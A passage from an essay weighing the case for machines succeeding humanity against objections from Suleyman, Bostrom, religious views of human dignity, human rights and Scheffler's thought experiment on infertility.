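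Supporters of succession can also cite Moravec's comparison of intelligent machines to children, since parents hope that their children will surpass them. They can add that succession need not involve violence. Over several centuries, people might freely choose to have fewer children and leave more of the world to machines they admired. Nobody would be killed or robbed, and human art and science would continue on a planet, or among stars, where people could never have lived.

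Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, starts from the opposite premise, that technology exists to serve people. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, an essay from November 2025, he proposes systems that surpass humans at particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, but have limited autonomy and remain under human control. He doubts that anyone knows how to contain an unlimited system that keeps getting smarter. He also makes a moral argument that, because people bear the risk, a benefit to machines is no reason for them to accept it.

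Suleyman also denies that AI is conscious. If he is right, and later systems are no different, succession would be a catastrophe even by Moravec's and Sutton's standards. Bostrom imagines a society with astonishing technology and nobody to enjoy it, which he calls "a Disneyland without children". Supporters of succession would need to be very sure that this won't happen, and they couldn't establish that a machine is conscious from its own reports, for the same reason they couldn't with an upload.

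Some theologians whom Tirosh-Samuelson cites accuse transhumanists of hubris, but the deeper religious objection is about human dignity. In Jewish and Christian teaching, people have dignity because God made them in his image. This dignity does not increase with intelligence, so a more intelligent being has no better claim to the world than a child or a person with dementia. Someone can accept this conclusion without believing in God, and it is also the best answer to the eugenicists, who ranked human lives by ability.

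Eight billion people have a human right to live and to have a say in how they are governed. No researcher or company may give up these rights without their consent, however good the AI that replaces them, because a gain for the AI doesn't compensate the people it displaces.

These objections are decisive against replacement that is forced or that a few companies choose for everyone. They are much weaker against slow, voluntary replacement in which every person lives out a full life and the machines really are conscious. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler suggests what might still be wrong with that version. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he imagines that everyone becomes infertile, so nobody dies early but no new people are born. He thinks many of the things we care about would come to seem pointless, because we rely on others to carry them on after us.

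Moravec would answer that machines could carry on people's projects. That is plausible for some projects. A mathematician might be content to leave her unsolved problems to a machine that loved mathematics, but someone who teaches her grandchildren the songs of her village seems less likely to be content to leave that to a machine.
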